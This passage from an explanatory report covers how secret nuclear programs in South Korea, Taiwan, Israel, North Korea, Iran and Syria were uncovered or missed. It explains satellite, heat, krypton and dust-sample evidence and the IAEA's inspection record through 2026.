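Washington pressed both South Korea and its suppliers. It asked France to give up the sale, while Canada made its nuclear exports conditional on South Korea joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea did in April 1975. American diplomats warned Seoul that going ahead would endanger the wider security relationship and US financing for a nuclear power station. Park's government cancelled the French contract in January 1976, before the plant was built.

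South Korean scientists still did some sensitive research after the purchase was stopped. In August 2004, while making its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that some of its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced only about 0.2 grams, enriched to 10 percent on average, though a small amount reached 77 percent. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. It should have reported both experiments at the time. The government said it had not authorized the laser work and had learned of it only recently.

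These quantities were thousands of times too small for a bomb, and the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. IAEA inspectors had earlier found suspicious plutonium traces in samples from the 1990s and been refused a visit to the laser laboratory, but South Korea disclosed the laser work only when the Additional Protocol required it to report such research.

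### Why pressure worked in two cases

Washington discovered South Korea's reprocessing plant when it was still a contract, and Taiwan's while it was under construction. Israel's was already producing plutonium when sources described it in February 1967. It is easier for a government to stop a delivery than to dismantle a finished plant. Suppliers can also help stop a delivery, but by 1967 France had nothing left to withhold from Dimona.

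South Korea and Taiwan also had more to lose by defying the United States. In the 1970s, the United States was bound by treaty to defend both, and it kept troops in South Korea. It remained Taiwan's main source of arms even after ending their treaty. Israel had no such guarantee, and through most of the 1960s it bought its major weapons from France. Cohen (2006), in *Israel crosses the threshold*, describes the resulting dilemma for the United States, which had refused to guarantee Israel's borders and so could hardly deny it the ultimate means of defense.

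Still, Washington had some influence over Israel. Kennedy used it to obtain regular visits, but his successors did not use it to secure better terms. In December 1964 American officials wrote down what a credible inspection would require, and the next month they went ahead with a visit that did not meet those requirements. Visits under such weak rules may have been worse than none, because each clean report gave officials a reason to discount other evidence. With Taiwan, the United States insisted on dismantling equipment instead of settling for reassurance. By then India's nuclear test had made the danger harder to ignore, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel never joined, gave Washington a clearer standard to enforce.

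The United States had inside information about both Israel and Taiwan, so that alone does not explain the different outcomes. The Israeli sources of 1967 were right about the reprocessing plant, but American officials could not confirm their claims and had already accepted years of contrary reports. They had better reason to believe Chang, who held a senior position and had supplied information over several years, and the United States was ready to confront Taiwan with what he revealed.

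## What did physical traces reveal in North Korea, and what did they miss?

Informants told the United States about the secret plants in Israel and Taiwan. In North Korea, one of the most closed countries, outsiders had to rely much more on physical traces, such as the shape of a building seen from above, the heat coming off it, or dust on its walls. Within months of the first inspections, these traces showed that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium. They were far less useful for detecting uranium enrichment. A plant with 2,000 centrifuges went unnoticed until North Korea showed it to an American visitor.

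### How far away each trace can be detected

Satellites can photograph a site anywhere on Earth, but a building's appearance may not reveal its purpose. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* judges that analysts can easily identify uranium mines, uranium mills and existing plutonium production plants from above. Analysts also look at roads, power lines, water pipes and fences, though these can mislead, as the lack of fences at Tarmiya in Iraq did.

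Heat is the best sign of a working reactor. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. A reactor that makes ten times that much in a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. It has to release the heat into the air or a river, where infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. For this reason, the National Academies consider it practically impossible to hide plutonium production.

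A reprocessing plant could fit underground, but it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and escapes when workers dissolve the fuel. Krypton barely reacts with other substances, so an operator can trap it only by extreme measures such as freezing it out of the exhaust. In 1999 an IAEA study used emissions from Britain's Sellafield plant to estimate what a small secret plant would release. It concluded that an air sampler could detect the gas more than 100 kilometers downwind in stable weather. Twenty-six stations would probably be enough to cover the parts of a million-square-kilometer area of the Middle East where such a plant could plausibly operate. Weather, other countries' reprocessing and the operator's skill would all affect detection.

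Uranium and plutonium particles in wiped dust, the kind of evidence that exposed Iraq's enrichment, can also show how long fuel spent in a reactor and when someone separated the plutonium. But inspectors must already be at the right building to collect the dust. Radiation from the material doesn't help much in a search, because detectors pick it up only within about 100 meters and shielding blocks it easily.

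A centrifuge plant is hard to detect with any of these methods. To make enough highly enriched uranium for ten bombs a year, it would need roughly 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square meters of floor space and 300 kilowatts of electricity. Many commercial buildings are that large and use that much power, and a large AI data center uses far more. The plutonium reactor described above gives off over 800 times as much heat as the centrifuge plant would. Centrifuges also run under vacuum and leak very little. The IAEA study estimated that a plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even at the higher figure, the same 26 stations could cover only a tiny fraction of the area. The National Academies thought that air sampling for enrichment was practical only in small regions, and gave the Korean peninsula as an example. But the samplers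 would have to be close to the plant, so North Korea would have to let them in.

### Dating the plutonium

North Korea started building a reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, in the early 1980s. American satellites spotted the construction early, and in 1986 steam from the cooling tower showed that the reactor was running. It is usually called the 5-megawatt reactor, after its electrical output, and its design suits plutonium production. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. By then it had started building two much larger reactors and what it called the Radiochemical Laboratory, which US intelligence suspected was a reprocessing plant.

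Images had therefore revealed most of the plutonium program before inspectors arrived. They could not show whether North Korea had already separated plutonium, or how much. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. If this was true, the separation was only an experiment.

Inspectors tested the claim by wiping surfaces inside the Radiochemical Laboratory, as their colleagues had done in Iraq the year before. North Korea allowed this, probably without realizing how much analysts could learn from the dust.

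The dating method relies on plutonium-241, one of several isotopes of plutonium in used fuel. It decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium that is already in the fuel, so freshly separated plutonium contains almost none. New americium then builds up at a known rate, and so little of it decays within a few years that the loss hardly matters. If *t* is the number of years since separation, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is:

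ratio = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 percent one year after separation, 10 percent after two years and 16 percent after three. A laboratory can measure this ratio and calculate when the plutonium was separated. The ratio doesn't depend on the quantity of plutonium, so a smear of dust works as well as a kilogram of metal.

Samples taken from the plant in 1992 indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If it had done so only once, in 1990, the samples should all have shown a ratio of a little over 10 percent.

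An odd date could have other explanations. Dust from old and new batches can mix and give an average date, and plutonium looks older than it is if the operators failed to remove all the americium. But inspectors also found that the plutonium in the plant's waste had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that North Korea presented as its product. The mix depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so waste and product from a single batch should match. Together, the two findings made the declaration very hard to believe.

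Neither finding showed how much plutonium North Korea had made, so analysts had to estimate how much the reactor could have produced. The reactor had shut down for at least two months in 1989, which might have been long enough to replace much of its fuel. American intelligence analysts concluded that North Korea might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, while North Korea maintained that it had separated only 90 grams.

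### The refused inspection

The reprocessing waste might have settled the matter, because its volume and composition depend on how much fuel the plant has processed. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites near the plant that seemed to hold such waste. At one, crews had covered what looked like an old waste store with soil and planted trees on it. The other was a building with its lower floor buried under a bank of earth. Inspectors had visited it in 1992 and seen only the upper floor. North Korea said both sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work.

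In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, requested a special inspection of the two places. The agency had never before tried to use this power against a government's wishes. When North Korea refused, the United States let the IAEA show American satellite images to its board in a closed session. The IAEA had avoided working with intelligence agencies before the Gulf War, but its board was now judging a member state partly on images from another member's spy satellites. North Korea objected that a hostile country had supplied them. The board still supported Blix's request, and on March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

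On April 1 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), the board found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, a finding that was enough for a referral.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, after talks with the United States, but continued to restrict inspections. In the spring of 1994 it began to unload the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods. The IAEA wanted to set aside about 300 rods from selected positions. By measuring them, inspectors could have learned whether the rods had been there since 1986 or North Korea had replaced an earlier load and perhaps extracted its plutonium. This evidence was lost because North Korea unloaded the fuel so quickly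 and did not record where each rod had been.

The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994 and, according to the news site SpaceWar, accused the agency of serving Washington. Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang and helped restart negotiations. In October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor the freeze at five facilities. The agreement put off the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made, and the IAEA has never been able to answer it.

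### A false alarm at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge underground construction site in North Korea. The site was at Kumchang-ri, in the mountains about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon. Analysts could see the digging and suspected that North Korea was building a reactor or reprocessing plant in breach of the Agreed Framework, but they could not tell what the site was for. An unfinished plant produces no krypton or reactor heat, so looking for those signs could neither support the suspicion nor rule it out.

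The report threatened the Agreed Framework because members of the US Congress did not want to keep paying for the deal while North Korea might be cheating on it. North Korea demanded $300 million for access to the site. The United States denied paying for access, but it promised more food aid at about the same time. An American team visited in May 1999 and found a large set of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site had no reactor or reprocessing plant, complete or under construction, and that the tunnels were poorly suited to housing either. A second team found nothing new a year later.

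North Korea had about nine months between the newspaper report and the first visit, long enough to remove some equipment. But it could not easily have reshaped the tunnels, and their layout was part of the team's evidence. Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. The American analysts were right that North Korea was digging something large and secret, but this site, at least, was not what they feared.

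### Enrichment inside a known site

By this time North Korea was also working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. It had received centrifuge technology from Pakistan in the late 1990s, and by 2002 American intelligence had detected the program, probably from attempts to import parts, according to The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018). The US accused North Korea of running the program, which led to the collapse of the Agreed Framework, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In 2007 and 2008, American laboratories reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on aluminum tubing and reactor records that North Korea had handed over. The traces could have come from contaminated Pakistani equipment, and they did not show where an enrichment plant might be.

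For years, North Korea denied having a uranium enrichment program. It first admitted to one in June 2009 and announced that September that its experiments had succeeded, as Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010) recounts. By 2010 the program's existence was no longer secret, but foreign analysts did not know where the centrifuges were or how many North Korea had.

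On November 12, 2010, officials at Yongbyon took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues from Stanford University to a building about 100 meters long. Hecker had expected a few dozen centrifuges at most. From an observation deck he saw two long halls full of them, and the chief engineer told him there were 2,000, arranged in six cascades. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes a control room that would fit into a modern American plant, whereas the other facilities he had visited at Yongbyon looked decades old.

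Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008 to check that North Korea had disabled the equipment there for making reactor fuel. His hosts said that they had begun the conversion in April 2009, the month IAEA inspectors left the country for the last time, and had finished a few days before he returned. They had rebuilt the inside and renovated the outside, but the main change visible from above was a blue roof. The other project Hecker saw that day, a new reactor, was easy to spot by satellite because it began as a pit 40 meters by 50.

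Foreign agencies missed a centrifuge plant in the middle of Yongbyon, even though it was North Korea's most closely watched nuclear site and they knew the country wanted centrifuges. Inspectors at the site would have made it much harder to convert the building in secret, and swipe samples would probably have revealed the work once the centrifuges were running. Purchases gave less warning than they might have because North Korea probably made a growing share of the equipment itself. Heinonen (2020) notes that later reports by UN sanctions experts contained no tangible information on the equipment and materials the country was obtaining.

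Hecker's hosts rushed him through, and he could not confirm that the centrifuges were working. He also relied on the engineer for the plant's capacity, 8,000 separative work units (a measure of isotope sorting) a year. He calculated that this was enough for about 2 tonnes of reactor fuel or, if the cascades were rearranged, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He worried more about a possible second plant of equal or greater size elsewhere, which he thought would be hard to detect because this one had escaped notice.

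### The search for Kangson

There was probably already a second plant. In 2001 North Korea had started building on farmland at the edge of Chollima, a steelmaking town near Pyongyang. A US intelligence source told The Diplomat that the United States had noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010. The public learned of the suspected plant in May 2018 from David Albright, a physicist who leads the Institute for Science and International Security. Albright writes in *Revisiting Kangsong* (2018) that he had been discussing it with government officials for months. He gave its name as Kangsong but did not identify a building.

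A team led by Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, tried to find the site. The institute says none of the places called Kangsong on the team's map fitted. Then press reports in June gave the American code name as Kangson, Chollima's old name from the period of Japanese rule. US agencies often name North Korean sites after nearby towns, so the team searched around Chollima. It compared the large facilities there with propaganda films of the country's leaders visiting factories, and found one facility that never appeared in the films.

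The team then looked for physical signs. The main building was about 50 by 110 meters, a suitable size for centrifuges, and a wall surrounded the site. In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, snow covered the neighboring roofs but not this one, which suggested a heat source inside. Lewis said he could not tell whether it was an enrichment plant, only that it looked suitable and that nothing obvious ruled it out. A US government source confirmed that this was the place American agencies called Kangson. Without the leaked name, the team would have had little reason to single out this building among the factories near Pyongyang.

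Other specialists were unconvinced. *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018), published by 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea, argued that the location in particular pointed to some other purpose. Two years later Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, made a more detailed case in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). He saw no workshops for maintaining centrifuges and no air-conditioning units like those at the enrichment plants at Yongbyon and at Kahuta in Pakistan. The windows suggested that part of the building had a heavy upper floor, which would be an odd place for machines that need solid, vibration-free mounts. A full-size plant should also have needed 40 to 60 uranium cylinder transfers a year, but governments monitoring the site had told UN experts they had seen none. Heinonen concluded that Kangson more likely made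 centrifuge parts, though he wrote that only an inspection could settle its function.

The strongest evidence came from North Korea's own state media, which in September 2024 published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, among rows of centrifuges. NK News' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* reports that analysts matched the building in the photographs to Kangson, where North Korea had added floor space earlier that year. In its August 2024 report, the IAEA had said only that Kangson shared features with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. A year later, its director general, Rafael Grossi, was openly calling Kangson an enrichment facility.

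Heinonen reasonably compared Kangson with plants whose purpose was known and listed the differences. But he had only a few plants to compare it with, and North Korea could have built Kangson differently. His point about the upper floor looks weaker now, because photographs from 2026 show centrifuges on two floors of a newer plant.

### What the IAEA can see now

With no inspectors in North Korea, the IAEA follows the program through satellite images and published material. It still learns a good deal about plutonium. The 5-megawatt reactor discharges cooling water when it runs, which helped the IAEA count eleven short shutdowns and a longer one of up to 26 days in the year to August 2024. In December 2023, the IAEA saw steam and melting ice where water from the newer reactor entered the river, and concluded that this reactor had started up.

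Reprocessing is harder to recognize. North Korea has never let foreign monitors set up krypton samplers near the plant, and the IAEA relies on seeing steam from the boiler house that heats the plant. The boilers ran on and off in the summer of 2023, which the agency thought consistent with waste treatment or maintenance. From late January 2025 they ran almost without a break. Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2025) listed this among the signs that North Korea was reprocessing fuel again. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) gives 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium as a reasonable but uncertain estimate for that campaign.

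The IAEA now has a known enrichment plant to use for comparison, and this time it singled out a new one before North Korea showed anyone the inside. North Korea began a new building at Yongbyon in December 2024 and had largely finished the outside by early June 2025, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. That month Grossi pointed out that its size and features resembled Kangson's. On June 3, 2026, Kim visited an enrichment plant and state media published photographs. The IAEA compared them with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) reports.

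The IAEA thinks the new plant could hold up to 28 cascades. Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reports that the agency could not confirm how many centrifuges the plant has, how well they perform or how much of the time they run. Estimates of output therefore depend heavily on assumptions. VERTIC, a London research group that specializes in verification, estimates North Korea's total capacity at 90,900 separative work units a year, over eleven times the figure Hecker heard in 2010. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, quotes VERTIC's calculation that this capacity would yield about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, or fifteen times the IAEA's threshold for a first bomb. Euronews (2026) quotes Grossi as putting the existing arsenal at "a few dozen warheads".

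Satellites have continued to detect new construction. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, UN nuclear* (2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 North Korea started another extension to the plant Hecker had visited, and that it finished the exterior by late October. But images are most useful at places that analysts already suspect. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that North Korea was operating four enrichment facilities. The IAEA has publicly identified only three, including one that North Korea was still fitting out that year. If the minister was right, at least one more was operating at a location that has not been made public.

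## Who exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites?

American intelligence agencies had been watching Iran's secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak for months, and had told the IAEA where they were, before an exiled opposition group revealed them publicly. The group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), is usually credited with discovering the enrichment plant at Natanz. It described both sites, which were still under construction, at a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002. The announcement set off one of the most intensive investigations in the IAEA's history.

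### Natanz

In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), the NCRI's spokesman credited the findings entirely to the group's own researchers and an allied network inside Iran.

Jeffrey Lewis, who later led the search for Kangson, disputed this in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). He relied on a December 2002 article by Mark Hibbs of the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*, who reported that American analysts had suspected for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. They had reconnaissance images and data on Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the IAEA the sites' exact coordinates, and a handful of the agency's staff began studying commercial satellite photographs of them. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, confirmed the timing. *The International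 Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012) puts the briefing nearly three months before the press conference, with the caveat that it "reportedly" took place, even though Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time.

The dissidents also wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Lewis believes someone leaked the American findings to the NCRI, which garbled them. He offers no direct evidence of a leak, and an informant who knew about the construction but not the machines could have made the same mistake.

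American officials had an obvious motive to claim later that they had known all along, as former CIA director George Tenet did in 2004. Hibbs's article is better evidence because it appeared within months of the press conference. ElBaradei's confirmation is better still, since it meant admitting that the IAEA had known about the sites and kept quiet. It is less clear what first drew American attention to Iran's centrifuge work. Lewis suspects an informant in the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who supplied Iran with centrifuge designs.

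Publicity still made a difference. The IAEA had received warnings about Iran from several governments since the early 1990s, but it needed Iran's permission to visit any suspected site. Soon after the press conference, it sent Iran a letter about Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute also used the NCRI's information to locate both sites and buy satellite images of them, and published its analysis that December in Albright and Hinderstein's *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2002). Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, credits Corey Hinderstein as the first to say publicly that Natanz was a centrifuge plant.

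This changed what the US government could say. In August, a State Department spokesman had refused to discuss the NCRI's claims because they involved intelligence. *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran*, in Disarmament Diplomacy, records that the day after the institute published, another spokesman used commercial images to argue that Iran was burying the plant to hide it. The Arms Control Association notes that the institute's conclusion about Natanz also drew on unnamed "other sources", which may have included officials who had seen the intelligence. The institute's work was therefore not a fully independent check.

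Iran acknowledged that both sites were nuclear but said they were for civilian use. After canceling an earlier visit, it let ElBaradei see Natanz in February 2003.

### Dust at the Kalaye workshop

Building Natanz did not prove that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Under the rule that applied to Iran in 2002, a state normally had to send the IAEA the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Natanz had no uranium yet, so Iran could say it would have declared the plant in time. In February 2003, Iran accepted a stricter rule, which requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.

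The centrifuges raised a more serious problem. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) reports that the IAEA considered them sophisticated and the product of a long, expensive effort. Iran said it had developed them through simulations, without using uranium. The agency's specialists doubted that anyone could get so far without running uranium gas through the machines. If Iran had done that, it had used nuclear material without reporting it, which would break its agreement even if the program was entirely civilian.

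Suspicion fell on Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that the NCRI had named as a front company for Natanz. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied testing them with uranium. It let inspectors into part of the workshop in March 2003 and the rest in May, but refused to let them take samples until August. By then, it had extensively renovated the building.

The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002. It had previously told the IAEA that the 1.9 kilograms of gas missing from its stocks had leaked through faulty valves.

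Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested that Iran might already have made material close to weapon grade. Iran replied that the particles had arrived on used centrifuge parts bought abroad, which meant giving up its earlier claim that it had developed the machines without foreign help. The IAEA could test this explanation only by comparing the particles with equipment from the supplier's country, and in 2005 Pakistan provided some centrifuge parts. The results tended to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles, though the IAEA could not explain all of the low-enriched ones. The samples had therefore revealed a real violation and raised what was probably a false alarm about a worse one, and the IAEA needed two years and Pakistan's help to distinguish the two.

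Penalties were slow to follow Iran's admission. The IAEA had routinely reported earlier violations by Iraq, Romania and North Korea to the Security Council. But Gerami and Goldschmidt note that the agency's board took more than two years to formally find Iran in non-compliance, at a time when the Iraq war had divided its members. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The council ordered Iran to stop enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused.

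### Fordow

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom and that their intelligence agencies had been following the project for years. Iran had designed the plant, which became known as Fordow, for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for a bomb. When IAEA inspectors visited in October, they found construction well advanced but no centrifuges installed.

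A senior American official told reporters that Iran had written only because it knew the United States had found the site. The journalist Gareth Porter pointed out in Common Dreams (2009) that the US government had published a more cautious answer the same day, replying "We do not know" to the question of why Iran had chosen to reveal the plant.

Porter argues that Iran kept Fordow secret because it feared an attack, and disclosed it once the danger seemed to have passed. On March 29, 2007, two days after the US Navy began a large exercise in the Persian Gulf, Iran told the IAEA that it was going back to the 180-day rule. A politician from Iran's governing coalition said that the Americans might misuse information about nuclear sites. The September 2009 letter was on time under the 180-day rule, but the IAEA maintains that Iran was still bound by the stricter rule, under which the letter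 was years late.

Porter also argues that Iran started building the plant only after it changed the rule. US intelligence agencies judged in a November 2007 estimate that secret enrichment work had probably not resumed by mid-2007. But this shows only what analysts had detected. They had been watching the mountain because of its tunnels, but by the official's own account they did not see construction that looked like an enrichment plant until early 2009. Satellite images obtained by the IAEA showed building work at the site from 2002 to 2004, and again from 2006. Iran told the agency that work on the enrichment plant began in the second half of 2007.

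The images do not show why Iran sent its letter when it did. The dates do not show this either, because the letter may have prompted the Western announcement. Either way, Western agencies had identified Fordow before it could enrich any uranium, whereas North Korea finished its first large centrifuge plant unnoticed.

### The archive

In early 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of an archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the material to the public on April 30. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes about 55,000 pages of documents and another 55,000 computer files, which Israel believed was about a fifth of the archive.

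Most of the material dates from 1999 to 2003 and concerns a program called Project Amad. It includes an approved and budgeted plan to build five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. The IAEA had concluded in 2015 that Iran's weapons work never went beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and acquiring some relevant skills. Arnold and colleagues consider that assessment wrong. According to the documents, Iran had completed a weapon design and was preparing factories by the time its leaders ordered a halt in 2003. It was much further from having the uranium, because it had hardly any working centrifuges. Some research continued after the halt, partly in the open under civilian pretexts and partly in secret. The records mostly stop in the mid-2000s and contain nothing about Iran's intentions since then.

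Foreign agencies had penetrated the program extensively, and Arnold and colleagues say it is an open question why those agencies had not learned all this earlier. Satellites had photographed at least some of the evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security (2020) compared images from July 2002 and March 2003 of a workshop that Project Amad had taken over for work on uranium metal. Between those dates, Iran had added two pits, a security fence and a ventilation duct. As with Kangson, analysts can learn little from such images until other evidence draws their attention to the building.

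The way the archive became public raised doubts. Israel was Iran's enemy, and its intelligence service had sole control of the papers before copying them and choosing which ones to show visitors. Arnold and colleagues saw only a selection, and none of them was an expert in authentication or could read Farsi. They could not rule out that other files contradicted the ones they saw. They still found the archive convincing because it was detailed and closely matched the public record. Iran called the archive a fabrication and said the idea that it would leave sensitive papers in a random warehouse was absurd. Israel later gave full copies to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, which could check them against their own information.

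Inspectors could also look for uranium at the places where Iran had allegedly worked or stored equipment. In September 2018 Netanyahu identified a second warehouse, at Turquzabad in Tehran, where he said Iran was storing equipment and material from the weapons program. Satellite images show that Iran had removed a large amount of material in the months after his April speech. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the speech may have alerted Iran that Israel also knew about this warehouse. If so, publicity deprived the inspectors of evidence, although it had helped them get access at Natanz.

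IAEA inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019, after Iran had cleared it, and still found particles of processed uranium. In 2020, after months of refusals, Iran let them sample two more undeclared places, Varamin and Marivan, where they also found uranium particles. They had much less to examine at a fourth place, Lavizan-Shian, because Iran had razed it years earlier. Iran suggested that a third party might have planted the particles. In June 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible. He said the IAEA had concluded that the sites belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s.

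The particles do not prove that any particular document is authentic, but the IAEA collected them itself, so this part of the case does not depend on trusting Israel. Inspectors could visit these places because Iran was voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol at the time. Iran stopped doing so in February 2021, and the IAEA has not been able to visit an undeclared site there since.

### What inspectors can account for now

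The IAEA reported its findings in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated May 31. On June 12, 2025, its board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States attacked three of them on June 22.

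By the end of June, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and in early July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections. By November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi. But on November 20 the agency's board demanded detailed information on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the September agreement void. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped.

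In June 2026, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). As of mid-November, however, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station, once in early June and once in September. On September 9, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any resolution.

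The main concern is Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of it on June 13, 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that 60 percent material, which would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material monthly but have not seen it since the first strikes, and the IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material is. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure everything again, and any shortfall could result from bombing or from theft by the state.

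The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In March 2026, Grossi said a significant amount was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The previous month, the IAEA had seen in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly coming and going at the entrance, but it could not tell what they were carrying.

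Inspectors had lost track of Iran's centrifuges much earlier. Since February 2021 they have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests them, so Iran may have machines that the IAEA has never counted. Iran would not need many to enrich its 60 percent uranium to weapon grade, because most of the work is already done. By a standard calculation, raising all 440.9 kilograms to 90 percent would take fewer than 600 separative work units, assuming that Iran left the waste at 20 percent. A plant with the capacity that Hecker's hosts claimed in North Korea could do this in about a month, but would need about six years to produce as much from natural uranium.

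Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know where it is. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency admitted in its November report that it did not know the exact location or whether the plant held any nuclear material. In 2002, by contrast, the IAEA had the coordinates of Natanz but no declaration from Iran.

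Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. It has also told the IAEA to keep information about its program confidential. This concern is hard to dismiss, because Israel and the United States bombed sites that Iran had declared. The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board on November 19 that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Bomb damage also cannot explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of undamaged sites, such as its research reactor in Tehran.

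The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and Iran has complained to the IAEA about the reward.

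## How did Syria build a reactor almost unseen?

Syria started building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, with North Korean help. The reactor was nearly finished when Israeli aircraft destroyed it on September 6, 2007. Its design closely resembled North Korea's 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, which American satellites had spotted during construction in the 1980s. American analysts had images of the Syrian building too, but they could not tell what it was until the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs of its interior. The IAEA learned of the reactor only after the bombing. The site is usually called Al Kibar, but the IAEA calls it Dair Alzour.

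### A plain building in a canyon

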